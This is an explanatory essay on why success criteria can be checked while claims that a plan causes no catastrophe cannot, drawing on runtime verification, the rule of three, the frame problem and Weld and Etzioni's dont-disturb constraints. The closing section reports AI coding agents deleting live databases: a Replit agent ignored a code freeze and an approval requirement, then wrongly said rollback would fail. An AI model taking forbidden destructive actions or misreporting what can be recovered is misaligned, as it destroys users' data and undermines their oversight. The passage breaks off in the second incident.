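# Specified Success Criteria and Open-Ended Catastrophic Consequences

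## Showing that a plan works and showing that it causes no catastrophe

A success criterion is a condition, fixed before a plan begins, that the result either meets or does not meet, such as a bridge carrying its rated load. The claim that a plan will cause no catastrophe, meaning a harm so large or so irreversible that people cannot allow it to happen even once, has a different logical form. It covers every consequence of the plan at every later time, including consequences nobody has thought of. This difference matters wherever somebody has to approve an action before its effects are visible, as in medicine, nuclear engineering and the release of new chemicals or organisms. It also matters for AI systems that propose and carry out plans.

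Take an invented example. A town has a lake that fills with toxic algae every summer. The council asks an AI system for a remedy, and the system proposes releasing an engineered microbe that kills the algae. The council writes down what it will count as success: on day 30 after the release, the concentration of chlorophyll, the green pigment that serves as a measure of algae, must be below 10 micrograms per litre at a fixed sampling point. If s₃₀ stands for the state of the lake on day 30 and c(s₃₀) for the chlorophyll reading, the criterion is a predicate G, meaning a function that returns true or false:

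G(s₃₀) is true if c(s₃₀) < 10, and false otherwise.

G concerns one state at one time. A technician with a boat and a sample bottle can evaluate it in a morning.

For safety, let K be a predicate that is true of any consequence amounting to a catastrophe. The council would like to know that

for every time t after the release, and every consequence x of the release at time t, K(x) is false.

The safety claim is a universal negative, a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists or will happen. On the day of the release both claims are forecasts, and the council may well be more confident that the microbe will do no great harm than that it will work. But a single reading on day 30 settles G, whereas no reading on any day confirms the safety claim.

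### Four difficulties

The claim that a plan causes no catastrophe is hard to establish for four separate reasons: it covers every consequence of the plan, it has no end date, nobody has a full list of the routes to harm, and what counts as a catastrophe depends on values.

Universality alone makes a claim harder to confirm than to refute. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of white swans conclusively verifies "all swans are white", while one black swan refutes it. The reverse is true of "unicorns exist", which one unicorn would verify and no failed search would refute. The council's safety claim is universal, like the claim about swans, so one dead town would refute it but a thousand healthy fish would not verify it.

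Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that judges a running system by watching it, treats the missing end date exactly. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a finite stretch of observation definitive when the answer will be the same however the system goes on. An observer waiting for a good state can stop as soon as it arrives, but an observer checking that a bad state never arrives can stop only if it does arrive, and until then the verdict is inconclusive. As *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) puts it, a monitor for "nothing bad will ever happen" can therefore give only negative and inconclusive verdicts. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), add the case that corresponds to G, a condition on a fixed step, which a finite observation can either confirm or refute. The possibilities for the lake are as follows:

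| Claim | Can a finite observation confirm it? | Can a finite observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll is below 10 on day 30 | Yes | Yes |
| The microbe will some day reach the sea | Yes | No |
| The release will never cause a catastrophe | No | Yes |

The table assumes an observer who knows nothing about how the system works. An observer with a model of the system can conclude more. In Bollig's example, a system at some point produces either a signal r or an error e, exactly one of them and only once. An observer who knows this and sees r can conclude that no error will ever occur, even though the system runs forever. Similarly, if biologists knew that the microbe leaves nothing harmful behind once extinct, a test showing extinction on day 90 would let the council rule out any later harm. But someone would first have to establish that the microbe leaves nothing harmful behind,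 which is itself a universal negative.

The council could also set a time limit and claim only that no catastrophe will follow within fifty years. But observation can't confirm that claim until the fifty years are over, long after the council has to decide, and the claim doesn't cover later harm.

A catastrophic outcome can be easy to define even when the causal paths from the plan to that outcome are hard to list completely. "The release causes more than a million deaths" is about as precise as the chlorophyll threshold, even if tracing each death to its cause would take work. This definition lets us recognise the disaster once it has happened, but it provides no method for finding the paths that lead to it. The dying algae might release their toxin into the drinking water all at once. The microbe might pass a gene to a bacterium that infects people, or it might drift downstream and attack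 the algae at the base of a coastal fishery. A biologist could keep extending this list and still be unable to tell from it whether it was complete.

Choosing K requires value judgments. A threshold of a million deaths excludes a release that kills 900,000 people, as well as one that kills nobody but wipes out every fish in the river basin. Measurement can't settle whether the loss of a species, the ruin of a fishing town, or harm to people not yet born should count. The council can stipulate an answer, which gives it a more precise claim to test, but that claim won't cover the harms it has excluded.

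These difficulties are separate, so solving one can leave the others in place. Defining catastrophe as a specified number of deaths removes the dispute over values, but the routes to catastrophe remain unlisted. A deadline removes the endless future without settling the dispute over values or listing the routes. Even without a deadline, an infinite domain doesn't by itself rule out proof, since mathematicians prove universal claims about infinite domains.

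### A universal negative with a proof

The Riemann zeta function is defined by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s whose real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. It can be stated as a universal negative, that no nontrivial zero lies off that vertical line.

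The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis has long been that every nontrivial zero checked lies on the critical line. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²*, verified this by rigorous computation for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. No engineer will ever have a test record this good, but the hypothesis is still open because infinitely many zeros lie higher up.

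On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof covering all of them, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors in other programming languages, had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers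 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n above 2, is also a universal negative. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had formalized a complete proof of it in Lean in September 2026.

This universal negative could be proved because its domain is exactly defined, so universal negatives are not inherently hard to prove. A counterexample would have to be a complex number, the definition of the zeta function specifies what it means for that number to be a zero, and no fact from outside the axioms can affect the result. In the lake example, the domain of possible consequences has no such definition. A consequence of the release might be a molecule, an epidemic, or a change in what the townspeople drink. Proofs about software are an intermediate case, since they hold for a formal description of a program and apply to the world only as far as the description fits it.

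In *You Can Prove a Negative*, the philosopher Steven Hales argues against the saying that nobody can prove a negative. The law of logic that nothing is both true and false is itself a provable negative, and any provable claim P can be restated as the negative "not not-P". Hales also gives a valid argument that unicorns never existed: if they had, the fossil record would contain evidence of them, and it contains none. The council could argue in the same form that the microbe cannot cause a catastrophe, because if it could, the tests would have revealed this, and they revealed nothing. That argument is also valid, and only its first premise is in doubt. Palaeontologists have good reason to think that a population of large animals leaves bones, but nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that a month of tests on a new organism would expose every way it might do harm.

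Hales replies to people who demand certainty by saying that inductive arguments never provide it, for positive or negative claims. That is right, so the council should not wait for certainty. It needs an estimate of how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

### What a clean test record gives

Suppose the council pays for 3,000 trials. Laboratory staff first define failure, for example as the appearance of any of forty known toxins. In each trial, they add the microbe to a tank of lake water and monitor it for 30 days. No tank fails.

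If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%; with any higher failure rate, so clean a record would have been less likely still. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is

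p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 3,000 tanks it gives 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of operations with no deaths. They warned that a complication that has not occurred in a series may still occur.

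A bound of one in a thousand is reassuring for a skin rash, but for an event that kills a million people it still allows an expected thousand deaths per release. The council would need three million clean tanks to lower the bound to one in a million.

Even in ordinary medicine the bound can be weak. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, rework an example about a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make organs visible. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients to receive a new agent have none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so these results don't rule out that the new agent is more dangerous.

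Winkler and colleagues then add prior knowledge by assuming that the new agent probably resembles the old one, with an expected risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, the probability that the next patient will react is 0.022%, and the 95% bound falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the earlier figure. Choosing a prior meant to carry no information does not remove this dependence on the prior, because there are several standard priors of this kind, and with zero events they lead to very different bounds. Winkler and colleagues advise using what one knows and reporting the whole distribution. This is good advice for contrast agents, because there is an old agent to reason from. A microbe that never existed before has no obvious predecessor, so the council's answer would depend heavily on which comparison its advisers chose.

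The rule of three also rests on assumptions, and nearly all of them fail for the lake. The trials have to be independent, but all 3,000 tanks hold the same strain and much the same water, and the same staff run them, so one shared blind spot affects every tank. The failure rate in the trials has to match the failure rate in use, but a tank has no outflow, no birds and no town beside it. Failures have to appear within the trial, but the tanks' combined 246 years of observation include nothing after day 30 of any trial. The staff also have to recognise a failure when it occurs, but they looked for only forty toxins, so a tank containing any other toxin would have counted as a success.

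The council also cannot learn from repetition, as insurers and surgeons do when a failure raises the estimated rate and they change their practice. It releases the microbe once, and that release is the only trial under real conditions. If the microbe spreads, the council cannot recall it. Small staged releases, first in a pond and then in an isolated lake, would help address the differences between tank and lake, but only for harms that appear at small scale and before the next stage begins.

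### Known uncertainties and unknown unknowns

The council's advisers might not know whether the microbe survives a winter under ice. That is a known uncertainty. They can put a probability on it, buy a cold tank and improve the estimate. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has thought of, so it has no probability in the analysis and no experiment in the budget. If R₁ to Rₘ are the events that a catastrophe comes about by each of the m listed routes, and U is the event that one comes about by a route not on the list, then

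P(catastrophe) ≤ P(R₁) + … + P(Rₘ) + P(U).

Research on the listed routes improves the estimates of the first m terms. It changes what we know about P(U) only if an experiment happens to turn up something nobody was looking for. An analyst who adds up the listed terms and stops has in effect set P(U) to zero. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not in a description as absent or false. The assumption is sound for a railway timetable, since a train that is not listed does not run, but nothing supports it for a new organism. Economists and logicians have developed formal models of unawareness to represent this gap, but no model can fill in the missing items.

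Designers can sometimes shrink P(U) without naming what is in it. They could make the microbe depend on a synthetic nutrient not found in nature, so that it starves within a week unless staff keep feeding it. If that works, it blocks most long routes to catastrophe at once, including those nobody has imagined, just as a proof about all zeros removes the need to check each one. The council then has three premises to examine: that no mutation frees the microbe from its dependence, that no other organism makes the nutrient, and that a week is too short for lasting harm. These are still universal negatives, but they cover much smaller domains. This kind of argument favours plans whose effects are easy to bound, so it is also relevant to whether the council only has to judge one proposed plan or can ask for a safe one among many.

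### When the success criterion is the faulty part

This comparison may seem too favourable to G. Success criteria can be vague, hard to check or wrong, and the council's criterion has obvious faults. Chlorophyll levels indicate the amount of algae of all kinds, not the amount of toxin. A single sampling point may be in the only clear part of the lake. A remedy that sterilised the water would also meet the criterion.

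Even in mathematics, where criteria are as exact as they get, a formal statement can fail to say what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of machine-checked proof, gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, although no proof of it could. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result (OpenAI had not claimed that it did).

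The objection is right that the contrast is one of degree. A council that defined success as "a healthy lake" would have taken on most of the difficulties of the safety claim, and a catastrophe with a short and exactly known set of causes might be easier to rule out than "healthy" is to confirm. But the difference is still large. A faulty criterion is a finite piece of text that a critic can compare with what people wanted. Xena notes that any mathematician competent in Lean would spot the false Fermat statement by reading it, though for some theorems the definitions alone run to thousands of lines. A critic checking an incomplete list of routes to catastrophe has no complete list to compare it with. A faulty criterion is also easier to recover from than a missed route. If the chlorophyll reading turns out to be a poor guide, the council can choose a better measure on day 31 and test the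 water again.

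## The frame problem and Dennett's robot

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long tried to make programs foresee side effects, the changes a plan causes that are not part of its goal. One difficulty is the frame problem, which is how to work out what an action changes without considering everything it leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

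The first robot, R1, has to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and plans to pull the wagon out of the room, an action called PULLOUT. It does so before the bomb explodes, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out along with the battery.

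R1's plan met its success criterion, since the battery left the room in time. The robot had every fact it needed to foresee the disaster. It failed because it considered only the plan's intended effect.

The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. Placed in the same situation, R1D1 also considers pulling out the wagon and begins to deduce what would follow. It has proved that the action will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. R1D1 runs out of time because the implications are endless and it has no way to tell that it should consider the one about the bomb before the one about the walls.

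The designers' next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. They find it sitting outside the room, and when they shout at it to do something, it replies that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications" and adding each one to a list. The bomb goes off again. A test of relevance saves no time if the robot has to derive every implication before applying the test.

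None of these failures comes from ignorance. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the one probability that matters before the bomb goes off. The town council with the algae-killing microbe is worse off than the robots, because the fact that matters may be one that nobody knows.

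### Axioms for what does not change

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem in 1969, meant something narrower than Dennett did. They were describing actions in formal logic, and to prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with two formulas:

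After Paint(x, c): colour of x = c.

After Move(x, p): position of x = p.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the formulas, because they leave open that moving an object changes its colour. The missing premises are called frame axioms:

If colour of x = c before Move(x, p), then colour of x = c after it.

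If position of x = p before Paint(x, c), then position of x = p after it.

Two actions and two properties need only two frame axioms. With M actions and N properties, the number is almost M × N, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. If 100 actions each change four of 200 properties, 400 formulas describe what changes and 19,600 frame axioms describe what does not. McCarthy's draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) calls writing out all the frame axioms unreasonable and even infeasible for a general database of common sense, and adds that people never recite such facts when describing an action to each other.

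People seem instead to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A conclusion drawn from a default has to be withdrawn when there is an exception, such as moving A into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions.

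These logics had their own problems, such as the Yale shooting problem, which Lormand (1998) describes in *Frame Problem*. Fred is alive, somebody loads a gun, time passes, and somebody fires the gun at Fred. By default, living things stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. If the gun stayed loaded, Fred probably died, which breaks the default about living things. If the gun somehow became unloaded during the delay, Fred could have stayed alive, but this breaks the default about guns. Each outcome breaks one default, so a logic that only minimizes exceptions gives no basis for preferring the first. Later formalisms dealt with this and other cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is more or less solved.

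### What Reiter's solution assumes

The logician Ray Reiter published a solution in 1991 that needs no special logic. He replaced the frame axioms with one successor state axiom for each property. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives the general form, for a property F of an object x:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The formula γ⁺ covers every case in which a makes F true, and γ⁻ covers every case in which a makes F false. The symbols ≡, ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "if and only if", "or", "and" and "not". So F holds after the action exactly when the action made it true, or when it held before and the action did not make it false.

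Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, derives an axiom for colour. In effect, x has colour c after action a if and only if a paints x with c, or x already had colour c and a does not paint x another colour. Moving A to the garden does not paint it, so A stays blue. The same axiom covers opening a door or electing a prime minister, because a stands for any action. Soutchanski counts one axiom for each property and one for each action's preconditions, plus some routine axioms that keep differently named actions distinct. Without the routine axioms, the example above needs 300 axioms. The explicit method needs 40,000 in the worst case, because each pair of an action and a property requires one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

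This economy depends on the words "if and only if". A modeller who has stated that painting changes colour must add that nothing else does before concluding that moving leaves colour unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, call this a completeness assumption, meaning that the listed conditions are the only ones under which an action changes the property. Their version also excludes hidden outside actions and unnamed events. Soutchanski assumes that the modeller has already found and written in every indirect effect, and calls this a strong assumption. Lormand calls such axioms "hugely and implausibly bold".

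The assumption is false when somebody moves A into the pot of paint. It still follows validly from the colour axiom that A keeps its colour, but A comes out a different colour. Similarly, if a modeller wrote that the bomb moves only when somebody carries it, a robot could prove that the bomb would stay in the room when the robot pulled the wagon out.

Thielscher's own example is a murder in which a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. A witness rules out that the nephew poisoned the tea beforehand. Under Thielscher's axioms, unpoisoned tea can become poisoned only if somebody mixes something poisoned into it, so the milk must have been poisoned. But somebody could have coated the inside of the cup with poison. The axioms exclude that possibility only because Thielscher did not include it. This is the closed-world assumption applied to causes, and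 it's harmless in a puzzle whose author decides what can happen.

### A useful default and an unsafe premise

Some early planning programs used a cruder version of the same idea, in which an action changes nothing except what its definition lists. Dennett identifies this as R1's mistake. He imagines a robot that gets a midnight snack by carrying a plate of turkey to the table. If the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the robot's model of the world will still have the turkey in the kitchen. A designer can add a rule that things on a plate move with it, but each such rule covers only the cases the designer has thought of.

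The default still works well for reaching goals, because a goal usually depends on only a few things staying the same. In the example with 100 actions and 200 properties, suppose that each assumption of no change has an independent 99.9% chance of being right. If a plan uses ten different actions and its goal depends on five of these assumptions, the chance that all five hold is about 99.5%. The claim that the plan changes nothing beyond its listed effects depends on 1,960 assumptions, and the chance that all of them hold is only about 14%.

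Most of the unexpected changes would be harmless, but a planner that relies on the default has not checked which ones are, and a single catastrophic change would make the safety claim false. The calculation also leaves out any harm that none of the 200 properties describes.

The two uses of the default also differ in how errors are detected. If the turkey doesn't arrive, the robot has no snack and can go back to the kitchen. But checking the goal will not reveal an unlisted effect on something the goal does not mention, as R1's success with the battery shows. A planner with a list of protected conditions would check more properties, but it would still rely on the default for everything not on the list.

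A safety proof that uses "nothing else changes" as a premise is therefore close to circular, because it derives the absence of a catastrophic side effect from the assumption that there are no unlisted side effects. For the council's microbe, the proof would list the death of the algae as the only effect and then conclude that no other effect can do harm.

### When to stop thinking

Reasoning from a compact set of axioms can still be slow. Thielscher distinguishes the representational frame problem, the effort of stating what does not change, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing it. A program using Reiter's axioms may still have to carry each property it needs through every intermediate situation.

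The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the usual remedy the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts known to have changed and leaves the rest as they were. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. It records the cup's new position and the change in the cupboard's contents, but ignores a spoon that may have been in the cup, because its goal does not involve a spoon. This is sensible for making tea, but biased as a way of finding side effects, because it directs the robot's attention to the goal, and a harmful side effect may involve something unrelated to the goal.

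The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could determine that it had revised every belief its action affected. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, restates this as how a robot could be completely confident that it had considered everything important. Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Neither R1, which stopped too early, nor R1D1, which stopped too late, could tell when it had thought enough.

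To consider only what is relevant, a robot must recognise its situation, because relevance depends on the situation. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that writing rules for recognising each situation leads to a regress. To recognise two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face, and to pick out the features of a face it must have recognised a setting in which faces are likely. The program has to identify each context by its relevant features, which are relevant only in some wider context.

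Fast retrieval does not answer the objection. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to think of searching for both. Likewise, the council could look up in an afternoon what is known about the algae's toxin and the town's water supply, but only once somebody suspected a connection.

### What counts as a change

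Fodor also questioned the law of inertia. Its usual justification is that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his refrigerator is switched on at that time. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching the refrigerator off changes every particle in the universe, because each one stops being a fridgeon.

Logic can handle fridgeons easily, since one short formula describes what happens to all of them. It is harder to say why they should not count. "Most things do not change" is true only for a suitable choice of predicates (the terms that describe properties), and the law of inertia does not specify which predicates to use. Similarly, an impact measure (a number for how much an action changes the world) depends on which variables its designer includes.

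Fridgeons are changes that nobody should care about. The council is in more danger from the opposite error, leaving out a predicate for a change that matters. If its model of the lake includes chlorophyll, temperature and fish, but has no term for a toxin that only the microbe produces, the model will describe the lake identically before and after the toxin appears. More computing time would not help, because the program cannot deduce a fact that the model's language has no way to express.

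### Replies from bounded rationality and from critics of classical AI

Lormand reports that McDermott and Hayes protested that the philosophers' further questions had no connection with the original frame problem. They were right about the logic, since non-effects can be stated compactly without an account of relevance. But anyone who uses the axioms to judge a real plan still needs to know whether the list of effects is complete.

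McDermott also pointed out that people make mistakes. A chess novice has all the information needed to foresee an opponent's reply and still misses it. On this view, which draws on Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, a reasoner with limited time should use rules of thumb and accept some errors. Dennett similarly suggests that people seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did and check their progress as they go.

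Fodor replied that this does not explain how to separate what to consider from what to ignore. Wheeler develops this objection, arguing that if the rules of thumb depend on context, the reasoner has to recognise which context it is in, and the original problem returns. If the same rules apply in every context, there is no reason to expect what they discard to be irrelevant.

Bounded rationality is a reasonable account of how people make tea. If they miss a consequence, the harm is usually small and they can correct it. Progress checks protect much less against harm that appears late or all at once, and a check after the explosion would not have helped R1.

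Other critics trace the frame problem to an assumption common in classical AI, that an intelligent agent works by drawing inferences from stored sentences. Dreyfus and Wheeler, following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, hold that people mostly act through skills already tuned to their situation, so they don't have to search a database for what is relevant. Wheeler looks for a solution in robots that respond directly to their surroundings, and he divides the problem in two. Acting fluently within one context may need only special-purpose links between sensing and movement. Coping with an open-ended range of new contexts is harder, and he proposes that it requires systems whose parts continuously influence one another. Dreyfus thought that early robots built to respond directly to their surroundings "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem.

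Wheeler also explains that classical programs worked as well as they did because their designers put them in small, closed worlds, where the designers could identify every context and every relevant factor in advance. His criticism also applies to safety claims, but his remedy does not supply a safety claim. A robot that acts skilfully without listing consequences may avoid more accidents than R1, but an inspector would have no list to examine.

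### Tests of language models

Language models can pick out relevant facts from ordinary prose, and they do not store their knowledge as a list of axioms. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested twelve models, one of them also in a compressed version. Each model had to act as a city guide and was given ten facts, among them an old café, mimosa in bloom, train delays and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. It had to say which facts affected the route to the library and which it could ignore, then revise the route because of a closed path near the café and a further trip to a museum by train.

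Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. The average scores included:

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 |

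Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacity to give meaningful and stable answers to the problem. The better ones did R2D1's job without freezing. The scores are weak evidence because they came from a single model that was also one of those tested, although Oka hid the models' names from it. A bigger limitation is that the prompt supplied every relevant fact, including the building about to collapse, so no model had to think of a danger that Oka had not written down.

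*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) used stricter tests, with right and wrong answers, in fourteen toy domains such as stacking blocks and moving crates. It compared ordinary prompting with a method that calls the model once for each action to get the updated state of every object, then answers the question from the final state alone. In a domain called Mystery, this method raised GPT-4o's score on questions about effects from 45.5% to 91.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2% to 100%. But on questions about the whole state in the Visitall domain, GPT-4o's score fell from 80% to 53%.

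The mistakes resembled the classical problems. The model sometimes described an object as changed when the action had nothing to do with it, and sometimes omitted an indirect effect. For example, after a block had moved from the top of another block to the table, the model omitted that the lower block now had nothing on it. Wu and Liu also found errors in one benchmark's answer key and corrected those they could identify, but they didn't have time to check every item.

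Much stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, so the failures are poor evidence of what current systems miss. The designs matter more because they limit what even a perfect score could show. Wu and Liu's method gives the model a description of each action's preconditions and effects, and the benchmarks have answer keys because their worlds are closed.

### Noticing an effect and knowing that none was missed

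Examiners can measure the skill of noticing relevant effects by hiding known effects in a problem and counting how many a person or model finds. Knowing that the reasoner missed nothing requires knowing a universal negative, that no effect missing from the reasoner's list is a catastrophe. A high score on the test supports that conclusion only to the extent that the hidden effects resemble the real ones, and examiners can hide only effects that somebody has already thought of.

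In the blocks world, the rules fix every block, action and effect, so a program can go through them all and establish that none are left. That guarantee comes from how the world was built, and even a cleverer program would not have it in an open world.

A fourth robot that saw at once that the bomb was on the wagon, lifted the battery off and left the wagon where it was would pass the test that destroyed the other three. But suppose the battery's weight was holding down a switch under the wagon's floor, wired to a second bomb. If the robot had never heard of such switches, its reasoning before it lifted the battery would be the same whether or not the switch was there.

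## Software agents that finish the task and delete something else

Designers can list what a program must not damage even if they can't list everything its plans might do. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out how a program could obey such a list. In their example, a softbot, which is a program that acts by issuing computer commands, is told to bring disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. The order set a clear success criterion but did not mention the documents.

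Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. A dont-disturb constraint forbids the agent from ever causing a given harm, even on a direct order. A restore constraint allows the agent to cause disorder while it works but requires it to clean up afterwards.

### The two constraints

A constraint contains a logical sentence C, for example

written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file),

which is true of f if f is on tape or still exists as a file on the disk. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of particular things for the variables in C,

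if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". So if C is true of a file at the start, it has to stay true of that file after every step. The agent does not have to repair violations that it finds. If a constraint forbids certain files from being readable and one of them already is, the agent can leave that file as it is. No set of dont-disturb constraints can therefore contradict itself, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The agent can also delete temporary files that it created, because C was not true of them at the start.

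The restore constraint looks only at the final state, and the goal G takes priority over it:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

An agent that has to print a compressed file can uncompress it, print it and compress it again. Weld and Etzioni found this kind of tidying up easy in the cases they tried, partly because most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible. People have often made them reversible by adding undo commands to software and dishwashers to kitchens.

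### The tape example

Suppose the disk is 94% full and the planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions, considers removing paper.tex. Removing it has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning that the file no longer exists. Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of its effects against each dont-disturb constraint. A function called violation returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For an effect ¬P and a constraint P ∨ Q, it returns ¬Q, because once P is false only Q can keep the constraint true. Here P is "paper.tex exists as a file" and Q is "paper.tex is on tape", so the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape".

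Unless the function returns "false", the planner has to make one of four repairs:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the planner adds the action anyway. Removing a file that did not exist would lose nothing, but paper.tex does exist.
- Confront: if the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action runs. The remove command deletes the file unconditionally, so this is not possible here.
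- Evade: the planner makes the returned condition false, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape before removing it.
- Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to free space.

If the tape drive works, the agent archives the paper and then deletes it. Otherwise, it has to find something else to delete or decline the order. The test also takes little computation, about e × c comparisons for an action with e effects and a constraint with c parts. By contrast, Weld and Etzioni considered it intractable to make an agent prove in a general logic of time that each action is harmless.

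The test takes so little computation because it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that the agent is the only cause of change, and that every action has fully predictable effects. The description of each action must also list every fact the action changes, as Reiter's axioms require too. If the agent's records wrongly list paper.tex as archived, it will delete the only copy without breaking any rule. If a thesis on the same disk includes paper.tex as a chapter, deleting the file will break the thesis, but the planner will not detect this unless somebody wrote that effect into the description of the remove command. Weld and Etzioni concluded that the most important open question was how to weaken the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

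### Databases deleted in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit that writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, the freeze was a dont-disturb constraint on the whole live system. But their planner cannot add an action without checking it against such constraints, while the Replit agent had direct access to the live database, with no separate layer in between.

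The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to The Stack, said that the company had started separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now describes separate development and live databases, which keep changes made during development from directly modifying live data.

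The second company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms and already had a separate environment for testing. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent (the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a credential mismatch on 24 April 2026 while doing a routine task in the test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud host, but that volume held the live database.

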